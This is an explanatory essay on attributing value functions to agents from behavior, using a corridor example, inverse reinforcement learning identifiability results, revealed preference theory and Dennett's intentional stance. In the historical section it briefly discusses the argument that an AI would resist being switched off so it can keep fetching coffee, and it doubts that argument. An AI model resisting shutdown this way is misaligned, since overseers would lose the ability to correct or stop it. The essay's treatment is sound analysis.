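# Attributing a value function to an agent from its behavior alone

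## Four agents that behave the same

For every situation an agent can be in, a value function gives the total reward the agent can expect to collect from then on. The notion comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains agents by scoring what they do. Utility in economics and desire in philosophy are similar notions. Two agents can make the same move in every situation and still work quite differently inside. One may look its moves up in a list, while another predicts the consequences of each move and compares them. People who watch either agent act well are quick to credit it with a value function, but whether both agents have the same one depends on what "have" means, and the word covers at least three different relations.

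### The formal vocabulary

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, defines it by five components. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each such step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

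A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to the agent's action, or to a set of probabilities over actions if the agent randomizes. More general policies can depend on the whole history so far, but with finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A policy includes what the agent would do in states it never visits, so "behaves the same" is a strong condition. An agent that walks right for a thousand days and then left forever has a different policy from one that always walks right, even though an observer couldn't tell them apart on day 999.

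A reward that arrives k steps later counts only γ^k times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 10 that comes one step late counts as 9. The value function of a policy is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], where s₀ = s and π chooses every action.

A companion function, Q^π(s, a), gives the same sum for the case where the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest for a given first action. A policy is optimal if it reaches V* in every state. The optimal values obey an equation that bears Richard Bellman's name:

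V*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s') ], where the sum is over the possible next states s'.

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to. None of these definitions refers to the agent's internals. Computing V^π requires a policy, an environment, a reward function and a discount, but not knowledge of how the agent produces the policy.

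### A corridor with food at both ends

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 2, 3 or 4. At each step it chooses left or right and always moves one cell in that direction. Cells 1 and 5 contain food, and entering either one ends the episode. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10, entering cell 1 gives 4, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

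From cell 4, one step right pays 10 at once. No other route can do better, because 10 is the largest payment in the corridor and delay only shrinks it, so V*(4) = 10. From cell 3 the agent needs at least two steps to reach either end, and the best it can get is the larger payment one step late: V*(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cell 2 is the only place with any temptation. A step left pays 4 immediately, while three steps right pay 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The larger figure wins, so V*(2) = 8.1. The same arithmetic gives the worth of every single step, if the agent acts optimally afterward:

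| Cell | Q* of stepping left | Q* of stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 |

Right has a higher value than left in every row, so the optimal policy is "always right". It is the only optimal policy among the eight deterministic ones (two actions in each of three cells). The result depends on the discount, because right is better in cell 2 only when 10γ² > 4, which requires γ above about 0.63.

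The definition of V^π applies to bad policies as well as to the best one. "Always left" has values of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 at cells 2, 3 and 4. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step has values of about 4.38, 5.29 and 7.38. Neither policy is good at getting the larger meal, and the coin-flipper isn't pursuing any goal.

### What each agent stores and computes

Four agents live in this corridor, one at a time, and all of them always walk right.

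The table agent has one entry each for cells 2, 3 and 4, and every entry is "go right". On each move it reads the number of its cell, finds the matching row and carries out the action written there. It contains no figure for either meal, no discount and no information about where a step leads. Whoever filled in the table may have worked through the arithmetic above, but the table records only the resulting actions.

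The light-follower uses a heuristic. It has two light sensors, one facing each way along the corridor, and steps toward the side with the brighter reading. It computes only this comparison, which doesn't involve food. The rule earns the maximum because a lamp happens to hang over the larger meal, at the right end of the corridor.

The stored-value agent keeps the six Q* numbers from the table above. On each move it looks up the two numbers for its cell and takes the action with the larger one. It got them by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. All six entries start at zero and the agent wanders about. After every step from s to s' that brings a reward r, it moves the entry for that step part of the way toward a new target:

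Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ].

Here α is the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next cell. With α = 0.5, the agent's first three steps from cell 4 into cell 5 raise the entry for that step from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The entry for stepping right from cell 3 rises later, because its target is 0.9 times the best entry for cell 4, and the entry for cell 2 follows in the same way. Ding gives the conditions under which the entries converge to Q*: the rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and α must shrink over time, but not too fast. Suppose training stops once the entries are extremely close to Q*, and the agent then acts on these fixed entries. It has no map, so nothing inside it represents the fact that a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. It also has no separate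 record of rewards, because the entry 8.1 combines the size of a reward with the delay before it.

The planner stores no values, but it has a world model (which cell each step leads to), the reward function (10, 4, otherwise 0) and the discount, all of which the stored-value agent lacks. On each move it computes the values from scratch by value iteration, which means applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. It starts by giving cells 2, 3 and 4 the value zero. The first sweep yields 4, 0 and 10, because only the cells beside the food are one step from a reward. The second yields 4, 9 and 10, the third 8.1, 9 and 10, and a fourth changes nothing. The planner then compares its two options, steps right, discards the values and starts again in the next cell. Ding proves that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the method converges to V* in any problem of this kind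 with γ below 1. This corridor is short enough for it to reach V* exactly. Search depth matters, because from cell 2 a planner that looked only two moves ahead would find the smaller meal, miss the larger one and turn left.

The four agents have the same policy, because a policy specifies only which action follows which state. Someone with a stopwatch could probably still tell them apart, since the planner does dozens of operations where the table agent does one.

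### Three senses of having a value function

In the weakest sense, an agent has a value function if an observer can compute one for its policy. All four agents have the same one, with values 8.1, 9 and 10. Agents with the same policy in the same environment under the same reward function must share V^π, because V^π depends only on those things. So the answer to the opening question is yes in this sense, but the sense is very easy to satisfy. A ball on a floor that slopes down to the right has the same value function. The observer also chooses the reward function. If the observer swaps the rewards, so that cell 5 gives 4 and cell 1 gives 10, the same four agents have the values 3.24, 3.6 and 4, and walking right is no longer optimal. Even an observer who insists that the behavior is optimal has many reward functions to choose from, since many make "always right" the best policy.

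In a stronger sense, an agent has a value function if it contains an internal value estimate, a state that tracks expected future reward and influences what the agent does. The stored-value agent meets this definition because its six numbers came from rewards, and if an engineer swapped the two entries for cell 3, the agent would turn around there. The planner also meets it, although its estimates exist only during a calculation. The table agent does not, since its rows hold actions and no quantities.

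The light-follower has no value function in the internal sense. Its right-hand sensor reads higher in cell 4 than in cell 3 and higher in cell 3 than in cell 2, just as V* does, and the readings steer it. But the readings depend on the lamp, not the rewards, and would stay the same if someone took all the food away. They match V* only because of where the lamp happens to hang, so they do not track it. An investigator who merely correlated internal signals with V* in this one corridor would mistake the readings for a value estimate.

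An agent's internal estimate of V^π can also be wrong, whereas V^π itself is correct by definition. If the stored-value agent's training had stopped early, leaving it with 8.75 instead of 10, it would still walk right from every cell. Its stored values would then differ from the function the observer computes, and the observer could not detect the difference from the agent's behavior.

The strongest sense, and the disputed one, is that the agent values what the function measures. Writers on reinforcement learning often assume this sense without noticing. According to Ding, the central idea of the field is to "specify what the agent should want". That is a fair description of what a designer hopes to do, but the definitions don't justify concluding that an agent wants what it is scored on. In a Markov decision process, the environment returns the reward as a number, and textbooks deliberately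 place its calculation outside the agent because it defines the task. The corridor scores the table agent and the planner by the same rule, yet hardly anyone would say that the table agent, which is just three rows of a table, wants food.

The planner does represent the rewards and uses them to choose its moves, but whether it values them is disputed. One side holds that in a system this simple, to value a quantity is just to have it guide every choice. The other side can point to a fund manager who accurately estimates each portfolio's expected return and always buys the one with the highest estimate, but cares only about the fee. Unlike the planner, however, the manager has other desires, so the analogy leaves room for doubt. Even if the planner does value something, its behavior doesn't show whether that is the reward of 10 or the food at the right end, because the two always arrive together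 and the corridor never makes it choose between them.

The economists Rubinstein and Salant (2008) draw a similar distinction in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. They separate behavioral preferences, the ranking that fits a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude toward the options. In one of their examples, a man receives two candidates' files in a pile, with A on top of B, and picks A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate. In fact, like the light-follower, he is responding to a simple cue. He always takes the top file and ignores their contents. In a more extreme example, a person has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses what makes him least happy. A ranking fits all his choices, but it is the reverse of his mental preferences.

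These cases are invented, so they show that the two kinds of preference are distinct but not that they often diverge. Rubinstein and Salant add that if economists treated a person as a robot that takes in a choice problem and puts out a choice, finding a preference that fits the choices would have no mental meaning and would only describe a pattern in the outputs. This remark applies directly to the corridor.

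### How the question arose

Economists faced this problem decades before anyone trained a machine on rewards. In the nineteenth century, most of them assumed that people pursue pleasure, so that preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the break with this view to Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should use rankings instead. These rankings were still mental, since they were a person's own evaluations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to remove this mental element too and start from choices alone. His basic condition was only that choices be consistent, so that someone who picks one bundle of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first.

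Samuelson's condition was too weak to recover everything that the theory of rankings implied about consumer demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by adding further restrictions on choice, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) brings out the irony that work meant to rid economics of utility produced tools for extracting utility functions from behavior. Economists now use these tools to forecast new choices by fitting a function to observed ones and maximizing it.

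None of this requires the fitted function to be anything inside the chooser. Beck therefore distinguishes the research program from two philosophical claims often made alongside it. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The second is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choice. If the second claim were true of agents in general, the four walkers would have the same preferences, and examining their internals could reveal nothing more about those preferences.

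The first of two objections to it is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala, in *Preferences*, describes two diners who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences. Similarly, an agent in the corridor might prefer the food on the left but walk right because it believes cell 1 is empty. If we added beliefs to the description, the account would no longer rest on behavior alone, and inferring those beliefs from behavior requires knowing the preferences first.

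The other objection is that people cite preferences as causes of choices, and nothing can cause itself. If "it prefers the right end" only restates that the agent goes right, the preference cannot be why it goes right. In the corridor, "it went right because the value is higher on the right" is a true causal explanation of the planner's step, because the planner chose that step by comparing values. The same sentence explains nothing about the table agent, because the observer inferred those values from the behavior they are supposed to explain. At most, it might explain why the table's author wrote "right" in each row.

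It is unclear how many economists believe that preferences just are choices. Beck thinks the doctrine still has considerable power among them, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they have largely not followed Samuelson and that a psychological reading now appears to dominate. Guala offers a way to reconcile the two views. On this account, most defenders of revealed preference care little about the old philosophical program and mainly want to keep psychology out of economics. They also have a practical reason, since the theory of choice applies to committees and other decision makers with no human psychology to study.

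Philosophers of mind had a similar argument. Behaviorists held that to describe a creature's mental state is to describe what it does, or would do, in given circumstances. Functionalists replied that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, so silicon chips, vacuum tubes and flesh could all realize the same state, and one could study a mind without knowing what it is made of. It is less clear that functionalism allows a planner and a table to share a mental state, since the table has no intermediate states. Daniel Dennett held that we are entitled to attribute beliefs and desires to a system because we can successfully predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Ned Block, by contrast, held that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

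Reinforcement learning made the old question precise, and worries about advanced AI made it practically important. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of tic-tac-toe. One works out its best move from the rules by minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always reply as well as possible. The other reads its moves from a lookup table. They play identically, yet only the first looks as if it is trying to win, and Shah attributes the difference to what each would do if the rules changed. This matters because many predictions about AI concern situations that nobody has observed. One argument holds that a machine will resist being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. This assumes that the machine has a goal that carries over to the new situation, which a good record of fetching coffee does not establish. Shah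 also raises the possibility that people may ascribe goals to a system mainly when they don't know how it works, in which case the ascription reflects their ignorance more than the system itself.

In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that even the lookup table depends on a goal, because creating the table, or at least specifying it, must have involved goal-directed behavior. The reply was that the table was indeed selected from all the possible ones because of some goal or desire, but that this goal need not be inside the machine that plays.

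## What a policy fixes about the value function

Once someone has chosen a reward function, "always right" has exactly one value function, and so does any policy in any finite Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities that the policy takes the agent from one state to another in a single step, and let R_π be the list of expected rewards for those steps. The values then satisfy V = R_π + γP_πV, which rearranges to

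V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R_π,

where I is the identity matrix. Could a second function satisfy the same equation? Take two solutions and look at the state where they differ most. The rewards cancel, so the gap there is γ times an average of the gaps at the next states, and that average cannot exceed the largest gap. If the largest gap is no more than 0.9 times itself, it is zero.

The formula doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, but it requires a reward function. A designer who trained the agent can supply one, but nobody can look it up for a mouse or a machine of unknown origin. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward function from behavior. In the basic version of the problem, the observer knows the policy and the environment completely and is guaranteed that the policy is optimal. Even then, the behavior constrains the value function very little.

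### The rewards that fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. They let the reward depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition compactly. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

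(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is the transition matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is V^π. Multiplying V^π by P_π gives the average value of the next state if the agent follows its policy, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same average if the agent takes action a instead. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison. The formula therefore requires that no single departure from the policy lead to a higher average value in the next state.

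The corridor attaches its rewards to entering a cell, but the same reasoning works. Suppose the observer knows that only the food gives a reward, x at the left end and y at the right. "Always right" is then optimal whenever y is at least zero and x is at most 0.81y. If y is 10, x can be anything up to 8.1, including a negative reward such as an electric shock. Changing x within this range doesn't affect V^π, because the agent never goes to the left end. It changes only Q for the step left from cell 2. The policy doesn't fix y either. If y is 1,000, the values become 810, 900 and 1,000. If y is 0 and x is negative, "always right" is still one of the optimal policies, but the agent is avoiding the left end and is indifferent to the right.

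A constant reward always fits too. If every state pays the same, no behavior is better than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can ever rule this out, and that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do care. (In the corridor the constant has to be zero. Food ends the episode, so an agent earning 1 for every step would do best to pace up and down forever.)

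Among the rewards that fit an agent's behavior, Ng and Russell's method favors one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This picks out a reward, and therefore a value function, but these added criteria determine the choice, since the behavior fits the rejected rewards equally well.

### Potential shaping

The freedom extends beyond units and places the agent never visits. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer was potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s'.

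In the corridor, let Φ be 0, 4 and 8 in cells 2, 3 and 4, and zero at both ends. The reward for the last step into the large meal changes from 10 to 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. The reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 changes from 0 to 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and the reward for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 becomes 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. The new values are the discounted sums of these rewards.

| Cell | Original value | Φ | Value after shaping | Lead of right over left, before and after |
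|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.9 |

The ranking of the cells has reversed, so cell 4 is now the worst instead of the best, but the agent should still walk right from every cell.

The added terms cancel along any route. A step into cell 3 adds 0.9 × Φ(3), and the next step, discounted by 0.9, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s) for the starting cell remains, so every route from that cell loses the same amount and the best route stays the best. The ends need a potential of zero because no later step leaves them to cancel their term. With Φ(1) = 5 and zeros elsewhere, a step left from cell 2 would give a reward of 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, and the agent would turn around.

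An observer can use shaping to produce any values. To make the values equal some function v, set Φ = V* − v. If v is zero everywhere, the shaped reward is 0 for stepping right and −4.1, −1.71 or −1.9 for stepping left. An agent in that corridor can only avoid losses, but it walks right like the others. Shaping does not change the last column of the table, which holds the advantage of one action over another in the same state. But those numbers still depend on the reward, and watching an agent that always takes the better action reveals only that they are not negative.

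Shaped rewards are contrived as accounts of what an agent walking the corridor wants, but engineers use them because rewarding progress along the way speeds up learning. Suppose two stored-value agents train in this corridor, one on the plain reward and one on the shaped reward. Both end up walking right, but the first stores 10 for the final step into the large meal and the second stores 2, and their internal estimates rank the three cells in opposite orders. So if behavior is the only evidence, attributing a value function in the internal sense is no safer than attributing one in the observer's sense.

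*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to work by Porteus in 1975, which predates the usual citation. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that is safe when one knows nothing about the environment. Any other change leads to a worse policy in some environment. In a known environment, more changes are harmless. For example, raising the left-hand meal from 4 to 8 is not shaping, but it does no harm in this corridor. If the large meal were one cell farther away, it would be worth only 7.29 from cell 2, and the same change would make the agent go left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), later characterized all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of each task.

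### Any function will do

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action gives more away, because the frequency of its lapses carries information about how much worse that action is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work with agents of this kind. An entropy-regularized agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of its reward. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. If V and Q include these bonuses, the best policy is

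π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ).

Every action has some chance, and better actions have a larger one. Suppose the observer knows λ, the discount, the environment and all these probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues' first theorem states that for any function v whatsoever, there is exactly one reward under which the agent's policy is optimal and v is its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s')] + v(s).

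The expectation is over the next state s' that follows action a. The formula comes from taking logarithms in the expression for the policy and writing out Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The harder part is to show that the reward f really produces v and not some other value function. Let g be the true value function under f minus v, divided by λ. Substituting f into the equation for the optimal values gives

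exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp( γ E[g(s')] ).

At the state where g is largest, the right-hand side cannot exceed exp(γ max g). So max g is at most γ max g, which requires max g to be zero or negative. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g is zero or positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere.

A noisy walker in the corridor illustrates the theorem. It steps right nine times in ten in each cell, λ is 1, and eating still ends the episode. Here are the rewards the formula gives for three choices of v, in the order of cells 2, 3 and 4.

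| Step | v = 8.1, 9, 10 | v = 10, 9, 8.1 | v = 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (food) | 5.80 | 7.70 | −2.30 |
| 2 to 3 | −0.11 | 1.79 | −0.11 |
| 3 to 2 | −0.59 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 1.60 | −0.11 |
| 4 to 3 | −0.40 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 4 to 5 (food) | 9.89 | 7.99 | −0.11 |

The first column looks like a hungry animal that prefers going right. In the third, food has no special status and the walker dislikes moving left. All three walkers have exactly the same action probabilities.

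With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, the value of each state. The corridor, for example, has six rewards but only three observed probabilities. The policy does fix Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals λ log π(a|s). In every cell and under every column of the table, stepping right is better than stepping left by log 9, about 2.2.

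We can infer less from the original four walkers, because they never step left and the logarithm of zero is not finite. Their behavior shows that the action they take is at least as good as stepping left, but not how much the two actions differ in value.

Cao and colleagues also tested the problem numerically, in a randomly generated environment with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave an optimizer the exact policy and transition probabilities and had it search for a reward and a value function that would reproduce the policy. From each of six random starting points, the optimizer matched the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong reward and values. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because there was no sampling error to remove.

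### What further observations recover

Q mixes the reward for this step with the value of what comes later. An observer who could vary one and hold the other constant might separate them. The observer could watch two agents that share a reward but discount the future differently, or that act in environments with different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that if the pair of decision problems meets a condition they give, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is unique up to an added constant. In their numerical case, adding the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 let the optimizer recover the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

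The condition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For Cao and colleagues' ten states, the required rank is 19. With three agents, the matrix is correspondingly larger and must have rank 3n − 1.

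The test is simpler when the agents differ only in their discount. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into one matrix, must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The corridor fails this test because it has five cells, counting the two with food, so the rank should be 4, but it is 3.

The observer cannot detect some changes to the reward because every step leads from an even-numbered cell to an odd-numbered one or back. Suppose two noisy walkers have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and we add 1 to the reward for eating at either end, add 1.45 for a step into cell 3, and subtract 1.4 for a step out of it. A walker in cell 2 that eats at once gains 1. If it goes through cell 3 before eating at either end, it gains 1.45 − 1.4γ + γ², which is also exactly 1 for both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. Every route from a given cell gains the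 same amount, so neither walker changes its behavior. The observer could detect the change by watching a third walker with any other discount factor, or if the walkers could also stand still, which would break the alternation between odd and even cells.

Some rewards cannot be inferred from behavior, no matter how many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. For example, a farmer's choices don't affect whether it rains, so they can't reveal how much pleasure the farmer takes in rain.

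Amin and Singh instead let the observer design the environments. They divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity covers the constant reward and the choice of units and zero point, and nothing can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent has not faced the right choices, and a good experimenter can remove it in two phases.

The first phase is a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and arranges the world so that one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each round eliminates half the states until only the best remains, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In the second phase, the agent chooses, from every other state, between staying put and taking a gamble on the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until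 the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

Because real experimenters cannot rearrange the world at will, Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the observer saw the agent in only one maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings.

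If experiments of this sort succeed, the observer recovers the reward up to units and a zero point, and the value function with it. If the process never ends, adding a constant c to the reward raises every state's value by c/(1 − γ), so the observer can now rank the states by value. This recovery assumes that the agent has one reward, keeps it unchanged in each new environment, and behaves optimally for it there. Some agents do not meet these conditions, which is why there may be no reward that fits both policies.

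### When the agent may be choosing badly

People don't always act in their own best interests, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how the person gets from wants to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second a planner, which is any function, however foolish, that takes in a reward and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) explains the behavior if p(R) is the observed policy.

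The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof chooses a planner that returns the observed policy no matter what the reward is. Nobody would find such a planner credible as an account of a person. Surprisingly, the paper also shows that the natural response, preferring simpler explanations, does not help.

| What the observer says the agent is doing | Values of cells 2, 3 and 4 |
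|---|---|
| Planning ahead to get the most from food | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| Going right regardless, with a reward of zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| Grabbing the best immediate reward, with 1 for each step right | 2.71, 1.9, 1 |
| Choosing the worst immediate reward, with −1 for each step right | −2.71, −1.9, −1 |
| Planning ahead to do as badly as possible, with food counting as −10 and −4 | −8.1, −9, −10 |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But a short program can turn the policy into any of the three middle rows of the table, so these degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length. The last row is only two minus signs longer than the first, so simplicity is not enough to determine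 even whether the agent likes food.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is longer than the degenerate ones. It has to state how large each bias is, such as how much more irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It also reflects the person giving it, because American and Indian observers explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. Program length also depends on the programming language, and some artificial language would make the sensible explanation the shortest. They reply that any reasonable language can express their few operations briefly, which seems right, though it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

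For the planner in the corridor, the last row of the table may be only a difference in bookkeeping. One programmer stores the meals as rewards and picks the maximum, while another stores them as costs with the sign reversed and picks the minimum. This gives little reason to say that the second machine hates food. For a person, the two descriptions differ enormously, because other facts bear on whether someone enjoys a meal. But those facts have to come from somewhere other than the policy and a preference for short explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people, who often agree about what others want, must share assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. An agent's value function, including its sign, is then relative to such an assumption.

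In practice, researchers usually assume that the agent is optimal apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the assumption is wrong, as it nearly always is for people. For instance, a hyperbolic curve fits human discounting better than the exponential one in the standard model. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far an agent can depart from each of the common models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

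The corridor shows how a small error of this kind can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose an observer thinks the walker's discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. The walker passes up the left-hand meal next door for a meal of 10 three steps away. With a discount of 0.5, the distant meal is worth only 2.5, so the observer concludes that the left-hand meal is worth at most 2.5, when its true value is 4. This rules out the correct reward, and watching the walker for longer will not restore it. With the right discount, the observer would have concluded only that the meal is worth at most 8.1, which is vague but true. Such mistakes matter a great deal to someone trying to learn what the agent wants, though Skalse and Abate note that they may not matter to someone who only wants to imitate it.

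Most of this work also assumes that the agent's policy does not change. The stored-value agent wandered up and down the corridor before it settled on walking right, and an observer who treated the wandering as optimal would have drawn strange conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer from agents that are still learning what is rewarding, such as someone working out which kinds of film they like.

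How much a policy reveals about the value function depends on how the agent learns. One standard assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, which means that the average gap between its reward and what the best policy would have received shrinks to zero. This assumption doesn't determine how the learner ranks the options it rejects. A learner that always picks the first option has no regret if only that option gives a reward, or if all the options give the same reward. An observer cannot tell these cases apart, so its error in estimating the reward accumulates without slowing down. The observer can still work out which action the learner prefers by guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one.

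The alternative is a learner that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how sharply it favors better actions and its estimates of Q improve over time. This learner keeps trying the worse actions at rates that reflect their value, so its behavior gives information about them too. With β = 1, an action that it chooses nine times as often as another is better by about 2.2, as with the noisy walker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who just counts actions can estimate the true Q with an average error that shrinks as observations accumulate, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in the states it visits. But their proof first fixes the sum of the Q values in each state by convention, because the counts show only how much better one action is than another in the same cell, not whether cell 4 is a better place to be than cell 2.

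## Dennett's intentional stance applied to the four agents

Inferring an agent's goals from its behavior requires an assumption about how the agent chooses, and most people assume it chooses sensibly. Daniel Dennett turned this assumption into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. On his theory, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behavior when we treat it as rational. The four agents in the corridor behave identically, so they should all want the same thing.

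### A method of prediction and a thesis about minds

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett called the physical stance. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The opponent could instead take the design stance and predict the moves from the program, assuming the machine runs as designed. Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, where the opponent assumes the computer will choose the most rational move, given the aim of checkmate and its information about the board.

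In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how an observer can predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer first works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. A useful rule is to credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer then works out what the agent ought to want. For a person, this includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with whatever the person thinks will secure them. The observer predicts that the agent will act to further these desires in the light of its beliefs. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate when the agent's behavior requires it.

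Such predictions are often coarse. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and the strategy may not predict which of those the player will choose. Dennett sees an advantage in this, because the strategy assumes nothing about how an agent works and so can predict the behavior of agents far too complicated to follow in detail.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer explains and predicts its moves, not that it really has them. By 1981 he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts much of its behavior, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. On this view, having a particular belief is a matter of that belief being part of the interpretation that best predicts the system's behavior. The same goes for desires, since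 the strategy assigns the two together.

Suppose an observer knows the layout of the corridor and has heard that the agents are there to collect food. Each agent ought to believe that it is in the cell it occupies and that the larger meal is at the right end. It ought to want more food rather than less, and sooner rather than later. From cells 3 and 4 these desires favor going right, because the larger meal is no farther away than the smaller one. In cell 2 the prediction depends on the discount factor, and the principle that an agent wants what it ought to want doesn't determine that factor. If the observer assumes a high enough discount factor, the intentional stance correctly predicts every move of all four agents.

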